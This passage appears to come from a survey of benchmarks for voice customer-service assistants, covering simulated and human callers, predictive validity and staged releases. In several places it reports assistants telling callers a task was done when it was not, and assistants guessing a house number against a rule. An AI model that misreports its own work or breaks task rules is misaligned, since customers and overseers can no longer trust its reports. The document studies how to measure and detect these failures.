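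A text version of the assistant completed all 200 tasks, so the tasks are not difficult. The four voice configurations completed between 14% and 41% of the tasks in all three conditions. On the ordinary line alone, they averaged 64% for easy values and 44% for hard ones. The assistant's reasoning is unlikely to explain much of the voice configurations' lower scores, whereas it could explain more of the gap in *τ-Voice*.

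Success depended mainly on the kind of value. The systems got 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers right in all three conditions, but only 10% of addresses, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medicines. Dates and phone numbers have a fixed format that helps rule out mishearings.

The instructions told assistants to check a value by spelling when they were unsure. How often they checked, and what came of it, varied.

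| System | First attempt wrong | Wrong attempts that it checked | Checked errors that ended correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning setting | 69% | 66% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 65% | 64% | 37% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast | 42% | 94% | 24% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of initial errors that each system repaired by checking: about 18% for GPT-Realtime-2, 24% for Gemini and 23% for Grok. Grok checked almost everything but repaired about the same share as Gemini. Assistants often kept the wrong value or replaced it with another wrong one. Of the 347 values that were wrong at first, 26% ended correct after a read-back alone and 35% after both a read-back and spelling. The assistants chose when to check, so harder values may have had more checks, which would make checking look less useful than it is.

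Those rates are lower than the 50% assumed in the earlier example of an order with a name, a phone number and an address. If reading back corrected only 26% of the errors, the share of calls with all three values right would rise from 73% to 79%, not to 86%.

Stricter instructions helped more. When Ray and Barres prescribed each step (asking, spelling or reading back, correcting, and confirming), success rose by 14 to 31 points in all three conditions, and calls took 21 to 28 seconds longer. In calls that collected several values, checking each one against the right answer before moving on, and asking again if it was wrong, raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. Some companies could do the same with a customer number already on file, but no program can check a new email address this way.

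### The same call, several times

The success rate from a single run overstates how reliable an assistant is. Ray and Barres ran GPT-Realtime-2 with the prescribed steps three times on the ordinary line. It completed 74.5%, 75.5% and 77.0% of the 200 tasks, but only 103 tasks (51.5%) succeeded in all three runs. Another 86 succeeded in some runs and failed in others, and 11 always failed. More than three-quarters of the failures were on tasks that the same system completed in another run. A developer who fixed only the failures from one run would spend most of the effort on calls that might have succeeded the next time anyway.

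In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) at the business-software company ServiceNow found the same inconsistency between attempts in longer calls. They wrote 213 scenarios about flight changes, hospital staff administration and IT support, then measured the share that each system completed in at least one attempt and the share it completed in every attempt. The median gap between the two across 12 systems was 44 percentage points.

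EVA-Bench also sets a stricter standard for success. A call counts as accurate only if the final database matches the expected one exactly and the assistant followed the company's policy and pronounced details such as confirmation codes correctly. A separate score covers the caller's experience, based on timing, brevity and whether the conversation made progress. In May 2026, no system passed more than half of the calls on both scores. Riley reports that Grok Voice 3.0 reached 74% for accuracy by October.

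Almost all of these results are in English. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, December 2026) extended the benchmark to nine languages with the same tasks and company rules. Le Fil IA, a French news site whose articles are written by AI, summarises the results in *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026). All six systems did worse than in English, by an average of 17 points for accuracy and 11 for experience. The accuracy loss was 6 points in German, 26 in Korean and 35 in Japanese. Cartesia's system fell from 86% in English to 32% in Japanese, where Gemini 3.8 Live led with 50%, so the English ranking would have been a poor guide for a buyer choosing a system for Japan.

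Cartesia's system completed 86% of the scenarios in English, but only 7% in every one of the nine languages. The lower figure mostly reflects the difficulty of succeeding nine times in a row, which no single caller needs. A system that succeeded 75% of the time in each language, independently, would also complete only about 7.5% of scenarios in all nine.

Some of the loss in other languages could also come from the simulated caller, if its phrasing or voice is unnatural in Japanese, for example. To avoid this, native speakers wrote the callers' speech rules and identities for *τ-Multilingual* (2026), which extends τ-Voice to six languages.

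### Several requests and a television

Customers often raise more than one matter in a call. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) at the company Veris AI introduce VAmoS Energy, a benchmark of such calls. Their earlier VAmoS Bench had mostly single requests about credit cards on a quiet line, and voice systems completed 43% to 71% of them. In VAmoS Energy, callers to an electricity company make two to four requests. One caller asks whether paperless billing is on and then asks to turn it on, but only after the assistant has read out the email address. The assistant has 16 tools and can't open an account until it has verified the caller.

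Each of 14 voice systems attempted 100 tasks three times. After exclusions, individual systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of their calls, and the overall rate was 29.1%. Grok Voice had the highest rate, but its lead over Gemini 3.8 Live (40.1%) and GPT-Live-1 (39.2%) could be due to chance. Calls with more requests failed more often.

| Requests in the call | Tasks | Calls completed | Success per request, if requests are independent |
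|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 56.3% | 75% |
| 3 | 30 | 34.9% | 70% |
| 4 | 64 | 23.8% | 70% |

The last column is the success rate per request that would produce the observed completion rate if each request in a call succeeded or failed independently. It hardly changes across the three groups, so the fall in completion is about what compounding alone would produce, with no added errors from longer calls. This estimate is rough because the groups contain different tasks and only six tasks have two requests.

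The absolute figures are weak evidence of how assistants would perform with real electricity customers, because the researchers deliberately chose hard calls. They generated 2,008 combinations of requests, tried some on a reference assistant and selected 100 that it was likely to fail.

The effect of the background is better evidence, because every system had the same mix of backgrounds.

| Background | Calls completed |
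|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Street noise | 41.4% |
| Café chatter | 27.4% |
| Television | 8.6% |

The difference between street noise and silence could be due to chance. Television eliminated more than three-quarters of the successes, although its average energy was only 0.3% of a reference level for speech, or about 25 dB below it. Much louder traffic and café sounds did only modest harm in Laskar and colleagues' test. The television did harm because it contained speech. In the logs, assistants answered the newsreader or cancelled their own replies when the newsreader spoke, which is the same failure to tell speakers apart that Lee and colleagues found with interjections.

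Part of this loss comes from how the researchers connected the systems. They ran OpenAI's Realtime models without noise reduction and turned off the noise filter in Vapi, a platform for building voice assistants. Nine of the 14 systems completed fewer than 5% of the calls with a television playing. A vendor's own engineers might have done better with the same products.

Settings and components also mattered on the other backgrounds, where six of the systems used the same language model (GPT-4.1 mini), instructions and tools but completed between 17.3% and 36.4% of calls. Differences outside the language model, including speech recognition and timing, could thus double the number of completed calls.

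### Calls that only seemed to succeed

In VAmoS Energy, the simulated caller said it had got what it wanted in 2,072 calls, but in 1,122 of them (54.2%) it had not. The caller heard "your payment is recorded" but could not check whether the assistant had recorded the right amount, or any amount. If all 2,072 calls were among those that counted, a company that relied on its callers' opinions would report success in 55% of calls, nearly twice the true rate.

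Some of the 1,122 callers may have suffered little harm, because a call also fails if the assistant leaves out a required figure or changes a setting before confirming the email address, even if the account ends up as the customer wanted. But the assistants made exactly the required account changes in only 54.8% of calls, although they followed the rule about verifying callers in 99.0%.

A language model decided which calls had failed. Unlike the model that rates PolyAI's calls from the transcript alone, it also had every tool call and result, and a list of specific facts to check. It agreed with a conventional program on 99.1% of 744 checks. When the researchers reviewed the disagreements between the program and two such models, each side was right about half the time, so both methods make mistakes.

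These results cast some doubt on figures from live services. SpaceXSI says Grok Voice handles about 20,000 customer calls a day for the satellite internet company Starlink and resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. That rate includes any caller who hung up satisfied because they wrongly believed the assistant had made a change.

### When the simulated caller is at fault

Simulated callers make mistakes of their own, such as skipping a request, hanging up while waiting, or mentioning a figure they were supposed to ask for. The four benchmarks handle these mistakes in different ways.

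| Benchmark | How the caller receives the assistant's words | Caller's mistakes | What happens to those calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-Voice | Reads a transcript | 14 of 91 failed calls reviewed | They count as failures |
| τ-Elicitation | Reads a transcript | 2 of 90 failed calls reviewed | They count as failures |
| VAmoS Energy | Listens to the audio | 305 of 4,200 calls | The researchers exclude them |
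| EVA-Bench | Listens to the audio | Most of the 12.0% of calls that failed an automatic check | The program runs them again |

Counting the simulated caller's mistakes as failures makes an assistant look worse than it is. If the caller caused a fifth of all failures, as in the group of *τ-Voice* calls that failed on clean audio, a score of 51% might be up to ten points too low. But that group consists of tasks on which most systems failed, so caller mistakes are probably more common there than among failures overall.

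Meyer and colleagues excluded 402 calls, including 60 with wrong verdicts and 37 that their platform lost. Only 36 of the excluded calls, about 9%, had counted as successes, compared with 27% of all calls. Either caller mistakes usually ruin a call, or the researchers checked failures more closely than successes that had come too easily. The exclusions raised the overall completion rate only from 27.2% to 29.1% and did not change the order of the top five systems.

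EVA-Bench reruns a call when the simulated caller makes a mistake, which could favour a confusing assistant. If the assistant's muddled questions cause the mistake, the program still attributes it to the caller and runs the call again. Seven reviewers approved all 50 of the simulated conversations they listened to, but these came only from the airline scenarios.

In *τ-Voice* and τ-Elicitation, transcripts also keep the simulated caller from mishearing the assistant, so a mumbled confirmation code does not lower the score. The *τ-Voice* reviewers found the assistants' speech intelligible in all 91 calls, which suggests that this omission matters little for now. Ray and Barres found clear faults, such as mispronounced or missing words, in 2% to 4% of the assistants' utterances.

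A more serious problem is that simulated callers are more patient than real ones. The caller in *τ-Voice* never forgets anything and may stay on the line for up to 20 minutes, whereas some real callers to the Pittsburgh bus line gave up when the system kept misunderstanding them. An assistant that asks for an email address five times can still earn full marks with a simulated caller. The prescribed steps in τ-Elicitation improve accuracy but take an extra 21 to 28 seconds, and the benchmark counts the added accuracy but not the callers who would hang up during that time. Even the angry callers in VAmoS Energy follow their list of requests in order and never demand a human.

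The voices are also synthetic, so they are probably easier for the systems to understand than real speech. In *τ-Voice*, each accent belongs to a character with a particular way of speaking. Bogavelli and colleagues object that this mixes the effects of accent and behaviour. The 18 points that xAI's system lost might partly reflect how those characters talk. EVA-Bench varies accents and behaviour separately, and accents and noise changed some average scores by up to 31 points.

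A system's score depends heavily on which tasks the researchers wrote. According to SpaceXSI's *Introducing Grok Voice 3.0* (2026), Grok Voice 3.0 has a task success rate of 94.8% in Artificial Analysis's blind head-to-head calls, and scores 74% for accuracy on EVA-Bench and 71.6% on τ-Voice. Grok Voice completed 44.7% of the calls in VAmoS Energy. None of these figures predicts what share of a particular company's calls would succeed, though a system that does well on all these benchmarks is probably a better choice than one that does badly on all of them.

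Some benchmark makers also have a commercial interest in the results. Sierra sells customer-service assistants, and a benchmark on which other companies' bare models do badly gives customers a reason to buy a finished product. Veris AI ran VAmoS Energy on its own simulation platform, and its staff built the connection to every system. However, Sierra, ServiceNow and Veris AI have all published code, and Sierra's leaderboard includes recordings of the simulated calls, so a vendor that disputes a score can listen to them. Sierra keeps the official caller voices private to stop developers from tuning their systems to them, but provides a script that generates similar ones.

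## Test designs meant to predict live performance

A company choosing a voice assistant needs to know whether the systems that score highest in a test will also do best on its own calls. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast live results. Several groups have designed tests that should come closer to live use, and a few have checked whether theirs do.

### How to measure predictive validity

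Measuring how well a benchmark predicts live performance requires several systems, each with an offline score and a live score that use the same definition of success. In a hypothetical example, a company compares the live completion rates of four deployed assistants with their scores on two benchmarks.

| System | Live completion | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 92% | 66% |
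| 2 | 68% | 88% | 71% |
| 3 | 64% | 85% | 62% |
| 4 | 60% | 79% | 63% |

Benchmark A overstates every system by about 20 points but ranks all four correctly, so its Kendall's τ is 1. Benchmark B is off by only 3.5 points on average, but it puts two of the six pairs of systems in the wrong order, for a τ of 0.33. A company that picks the top scorer on B gets system 2, whose completion rate is four points below that of the best system. If the company uses A to estimate how many calls its staff will have to take over, it will hire too few people.

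Both scores also carry sampling error, and studies usually compare only a few systems. Four systems can be ranked in 24 ways, so a benchmark that ranks them at random has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the whole order right. With six systems, a random ranking reaches a τ of 0.6 or more about 7% of the time. If researchers try 20 such benchmarks, each independent of the others, the chance that at least one reaches that τ is about three in four.

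Li and colleagues compared 20 speech datasets with people's votes on six systems. In a regression on the votes, only two datasets had a significant positive relationship with people's preferences. One tested answers to spoken questions. The other tested whether models could guess a speaker's age, and every model did worse than random guessing. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that systematic errors matter to users, but with so many datasets and only six systems, coincidence seems at least as likely. Even a combination of measures explained only 30% of the variation in preferences. A developer who wants a reliable predictor should choose it in advance and then check it on systems that were not used to choose it.

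### TRACE: following a damaged request to its result

Ivry and colleagues designed TRACE (task, recording, acoustics, comparison and effects), a matched test for developers who want to evaluate an assistant on their own tasks. It follows each conversation until the task succeeds or the attempt ends. The worked example is the delivery to fifteen Oak Street.

1. **Task.** The developer writes down what counts as success and what the assistant must not do. Here success means exactly one active order for 15 Oak Street, within limits on time and turns. The assistant must get the number from the user before ordering, and it must not place a wrong order, even one that it later cancels.
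2. **Recording.** The developer picks recordings that resemble the service's users and requests, and notes any echo or microphone faults already in them. In the example, the developer also marks where the word "fifteen" starts and ends.
3. **Acoustics.** The developer makes a copy in which silence replaces "fifteen", as a short dropout on the line would. If nothing else available to the assistant reveals the number, the right response is now to ask for it. Had the developer added mild noise that left the number audible, the right response would still be to place the order.
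4. **Comparison.** Each recording goes through the same assistant twice, once in each version, with the same settings and a fresh conversation. A simulated user follows the same rule in both runs, and either supplies the number when asked or gives up.
5. **Effects.** The developer counts finished tasks, prohibited actions, recoveries and extra work for the user.

Ivry and colleagues illustrate the scoring with hypothetical results for ten recordings.

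| | Original audio | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order in place at the end | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Conversations with a prohibited action | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Task success: correct order, no prohibited action | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Recovery completed | 1 of 1 | 6 of 8 |
| Extra user turns per conversation | 0.1 | 0.8 |

With the original audio, the assistant once placed an order for the wrong address and replaced it after the user objected. With the number removed, it asked for the number in eight conversations. Six users supplied it and two gave up. In the other two conversations, the assistant guessed "fifteen" and placed the order.

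Both guesses were right, and the parcels would have arrived. Ivry and colleagues still count them as failures, because the assistant broke the rule that the number must come from the user. The rule also makes the score a better forecast of live performance, because a guess in the test is right only if it matches the address the developer chose. An assistant that always guessed "fifteen" would place the correct order every time in this test, but in live use it would send most parcels to the wrong door when it couldn't hear the house number.

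The 75% recovery rate excludes the two conversations in which the assistant guessed, because it made no attempt to recover in them. An assistant that asked for the number in one conversation, got it, and guessed in the other nine would have a recovery rate of 100%. Ivry and colleagues warn against ranking recovery strategies by this figure alone.

The 30-point loss also depends on how patient the developer makes the simulated users. If the two who gave up had answered, success with the number removed would presumably have been 80%, and the loss 10 points. The developer needs data from real calls to set patience realistically. Ten recordings are also too few for a precise estimate. The standard error of the loss would be 14 to 20 points, depending on which recordings failed in both runs, and reducing it to 5 points would take roughly 85 to 165 recordings.

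A developer can rerun the test after changing the assistant, for example to see whether asking "What is the street number?" works better than asking for the whole instruction again. Ivry and colleagues advise also running it on cases that were not used to develop the change.

They have not yet tried TRACE on real systems, so there is no evidence that it finds failures other tests miss or that its results carry over to live calls. They also point out that adding noise only to the first request can miss failures that occur when the clarification is noisy too. In the example, the user's "fifteen" arrives without noise. If the line dropped one reply in three, two of the six successful conversations would have needed at least one more question.

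### Weighting scores by how people call

A matched test measures the loss from one condition. To forecast a live result, a developer also needs to know how many callers are in that condition. If w_k is the share of live calls in condition k and s_k is the completion rate there, the forecast is

S = Σ_k w_k · s_k.

VAmoS Energy, the benchmark of calls to an electricity company, has completion rates for four backgrounds. The two mixes below are illustrations and don't come from a real service.

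| | No background | Street | Café | Television | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion rate | 38.7% | 41.4% | 27.4% | 8.6% | |
| Illustrative mix 1 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Illustrative mix 2 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 26% |

The forecast is 29% if each setting has an equal share of calls, which is roughly the mix the benchmark uses. It falls by three percentage points for every 10% of calls that move from a silent room to one with a television.

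The mix of quiet and noisy calls can also change which assistant is best. Suppose one assistant completes 45% of calls made in silence and 5% of those made with a television on, while another completes 38% and 20%. The first completes more calls overall only if fewer than about a third of callers have a television on.

The weights have to come from live calls, so someone must listen to a sample of them, including calls where people hung up early. Weighting also can't account for a condition the benchmark leaves out, such as speakerphone echo, which was among the complaints about Classet's job interviews.

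The number of requests per call may matter more than the background, and a forecast that weights the published scores by background alone leaves it out. VAmoS Energy contains no calls with a single request. While building it, Meyer and colleagues ran a reference assistant that completed 84% of calls with one request, 74% with two, 63% with three and 25% with four. If 60% of a company's calls had one request, 20% had two, and 10% each had three and four, that assistant would complete about 74% of them.

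### Checking simulated callers against people

*Sim4IA-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for programs that predict a user's next query or message, describes several ways to validate a simulated user. Researchers can compare the length or content of its messages with people's, ask people to rate how natural it is, or check whether it reproduces a known pattern of results for a set of systems. The last check comes closest to testing whether results with the simulated user predict live performance, because a simulated caller can sound human and still be much more patient than real callers.

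Some voice research has focused on realism. *Testing the Testers* (Andrés, Fedorov and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated calls from three commercial testing platforms. People judged pairs of calls on how natural the callers were and how well they kept to their scenario and character. Evalion scored 61.0, Coval 48.9 and Cekura 43.0. Three of the five authors work at Evalion. The comparison included no real callers, so it shows which simulations people judged better, but not which ones predict live performance.

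Andrés and colleagues also compared the platforms' automatic verdicts with human ones on 60 conversations. Accuracy ranged from 62.7% to 86.7%, and they estimate that a platform with the lowest detection rate they measured would miss nearly 40% of problems. A test with a perfect simulated caller could therefore still overstate an assistant's performance. *Prompts versus Rules* (2026), an audit of simulated callers, reports that existing test systems score the assistant without checking how naturally the caller behaved.

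*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* compares simulated and human users more directly, in typed conversations. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models played the same customers in 165 shop and airline tasks. The assistant, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

The simulators made the assistant's job easier. Short messages made up 29.0% of people's turns but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's when it simulated a user. Simulators also tended to volunteer names, email addresses and order numbers at the start, and they rarely complained. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people in the study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The main comparison used a single assistant, so it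 shows how closely scores from simulators match scores from people, but not whether simulators rank assistants correctly. The researchers recommend using simulators to compare assistants broadly, having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the ranking stays the same.

The study also casts doubt on the automatic database check. People thought the assistant had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed. Either judgment can be wrong, because customers can't see the database and the check accepts only one outcome.

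A simulation can predict the average success rate closely and still make large errors at individual levels of difficulty. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) picked 18 shop tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels based on how often GPT-4o completed them with a simulated customer. This selection made the simulated average 50%, and the average with participants in the United States was 45.2%. But with those participants, the success rate was 30.8% on tasks that had always failed in simulation and 39.0% on tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time. Across the six levels, the average error was 15.1 points.

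Part of the error on the hardest tasks is probably chance. Seshadri and colleagues sorted the tasks by their results in five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% fails five times in a row about one time in three. The error on the moderate tasks is harder to explain by chance. The simulator's average error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7 points), and the assistant completed fewer tasks for the first group. Changing only the model that played the customer raised the success rate on the full set of shop tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

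The most direct check against live results also comes from typed chat. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares real and simulated conversations for four versions of a card-delivery assistant that the Brazilian bank Nubank had already deployed. For each version, the same automatic judge scored 1,000 real and 250 simulated conversations on five criteria, such as whether the assistant failed to reissue a card. The simulated and real scores correlated strongly, and the simulator matched the real ranking of the versions better than a simple prompted language model did. Guardrails AI makes the simulator, and two of its staff co-wrote the paper.

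With only four versions, even a correlation of 0.95 has a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The comparison is also between two sets of automatic verdicts, so if the judge is too lenient about some kind of failure, the error will be in both sets and their agreement won't reveal it.

### Tests with human speakers

People can also play the caller in spoken tests. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (August 2026) introduced a test in which a paid participant gets a scenario, such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 or the earliest free morning. The participant calls two anonymous assistants in turn and picks the better conversation. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the assistant has to take an action, and language models judge whether it made the right booking or order.

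Participants' preferences predicted task success poorly. At launch, they liked a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live best, but it completed only 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% but ranked far lower in preference. In some conversations, the assistant sounded as if it had completed the task even though the final action had failed.

Artificial Analysis also runs many of the same models on τ-Voice 2.0, the newer version of Sierra's benchmark with simulated callers. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists both scores for 22 models, including these six.

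| Model | Simulated callers, τ-Voice 2.0 | Human callers, Speech Agent Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 | 82.8% | 93.0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 71.6% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 68.6% | 86.0% |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Mini | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| GPT-Realtime, August 2025 | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 30.1% | 94.6% |

All 22 models scored higher with people than with simulated callers, averaging 85% against 48%. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.49 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship), with a 95% interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.75. Extended thinking more than doubled Gemini 3.8 Live's score with simulated callers, but the version without it scored higher with people.

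The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simulation, because the tasks differ. Sierra's τ-Voice tasks involve long company policies, while the Arena's are mostly short bookings and orders. The human scores are also close together, with 16 of the 22 models between 86% and 95%. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* gives margins of error of about three to five points for scores in this range, so much of the order among those 16 could be chance, which no benchmark could predict well. τ-Voice would probably underestimate performance for a company that takes simple bookings, and the Arena might overestimate it for one with complicated policies.

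Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* excludes conversations in which the participant abandoned the assigned task. This exclusion is reasonable when someone ignores the instructions, but it could also remove a participant who gave up because the assistant kept mishearing them. The participants are also paid to finish, unlike the people who phoned the Pittsburgh bus line.

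Voice Showdown, which Scale AI runs on its own chat platform, uses people's real conversations instead. For fewer than 5% of spoken prompts, the platform gives the user replies from two unnamed models and asks which is better. Users speak more than 60 languages and talk from wherever they happen to be. GPT-Realtime 1.5 had clearly beaten its predecessor on Audio MultiChallenge, but in Voice Showdown it came last of six models with spoken replies, scoring 920 points to the older version's 962. Gosai and colleagues attribute about half of its losses to misunderstood speech.

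Voice Showdown still leaves out much of what makes phone calls difficult. It collects no votes on utterances shorter than five seconds or on replies such as "okay", which excludes one-word answers. The median prompt lasts 11 seconds. Small talk and general questions make up about three-quarters of prompts, and people vote for the reply they prefer, so the votes don't measure whether an assistant changed the right record. The benchmark's turn-based format also can't measure interruptions, which Scale AI plans to add.

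### Releasing to a share of callers

In a staged release, a company sends a small random share of live calls to the new version, compares the outcomes with those of the old one, and raises the share if the results are good enough. This measures live performance directly, but any failures affect real customers.

Nubank uses simulation to decide which versions of its chat assistant are worth the risk of a live trial. The team states in advance what a change should improve and what counts as passing. It then runs the old and new versions with the same simulator settings. Only versions that pass go to a live trial. In one round, Alcobaça and colleagues screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and chose one built on an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. In the live trial, the share of chats that customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points,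 with no significant change in customer satisfaction.

The trial shows that the screening found a good version. It doesn't show that the rejected versions were worse, because they never went live. To measure how often the simulator rejects a good version, Nubank would have to give a few rejected versions to a small share of customers.

A staged release can also be slow. Suppose a service takes 2,000 calls a day, completes 70% of them, and sends 5% to a new version. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 65%, the service must send about 750 calls to the new version, which takes just over a week. In that time, about 37 callers fail who would have succeeded with the old version. Detecting a two-point drop takes about 4,500 calls, or more than six weeks.

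Rare but serious errors are even harder to detect. If the new version sent one payment in a thousand to the wrong account, there would be an almost 50% chance of seeing no such error in 750 payment calls. A matched test can produce the conditions for that error hundreds of times without moving real money.

### Cost, control, privacy and realism

| Design | Cost | Control | Privacy | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
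| Matched test such as TRACE | Low after the developer has written the rules | High, since only the audio differs | Speakers must consent to the recordings | Low, with one chosen fault and scripted replies |
| Weighting by conditions | Low, but someone must sample live calls | Depends on the test behind it | Needs access to live audio | Limited to conditions in the benchmark |
| Simulated callers | Low per call | High, though the caller's wording varies | No customer data, unless the company builds callers from its logs | Real tasks, but callers who are too helpful |
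| Recruited callers | Payment for every call | Moderate, with the same scenario for each system | Invented names and accounts | Real voices, assigned goals |
| Votes by a platform's users | Needs a platform with many users | Low, since users choose the topic | Uses private conversations | Real purposes, but mostly not phone tasks |
| Staged release | Engineering time and some failed calls | Random assignment, but no control over callers | Real customers and accounts | Highest |

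Cost is a smaller obstacle than the table might suggest. The assistants in VAmoS Energy cost between 5 and 63 cents a call, not counting telephony and hosting. Li and colleagues paid participants $2.50 for ten votes, or about $1,900 for all 7,500 votes. Getting live results to compare with the test scores is harder, because most companies keep their results private and few outsiders can put several systems on the same phone line.

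A company that updates its assistant regularly can check for itself whether offline scores predict live performance by recording each version's offline scores and its completion rate in the staged release. After ten versions, a correlation of 0.8 between an offline score and the completion rate would have a 95% interval from about 0.34 to 0.95. That interval is still wide, but the evidence would come from the company's own callers.
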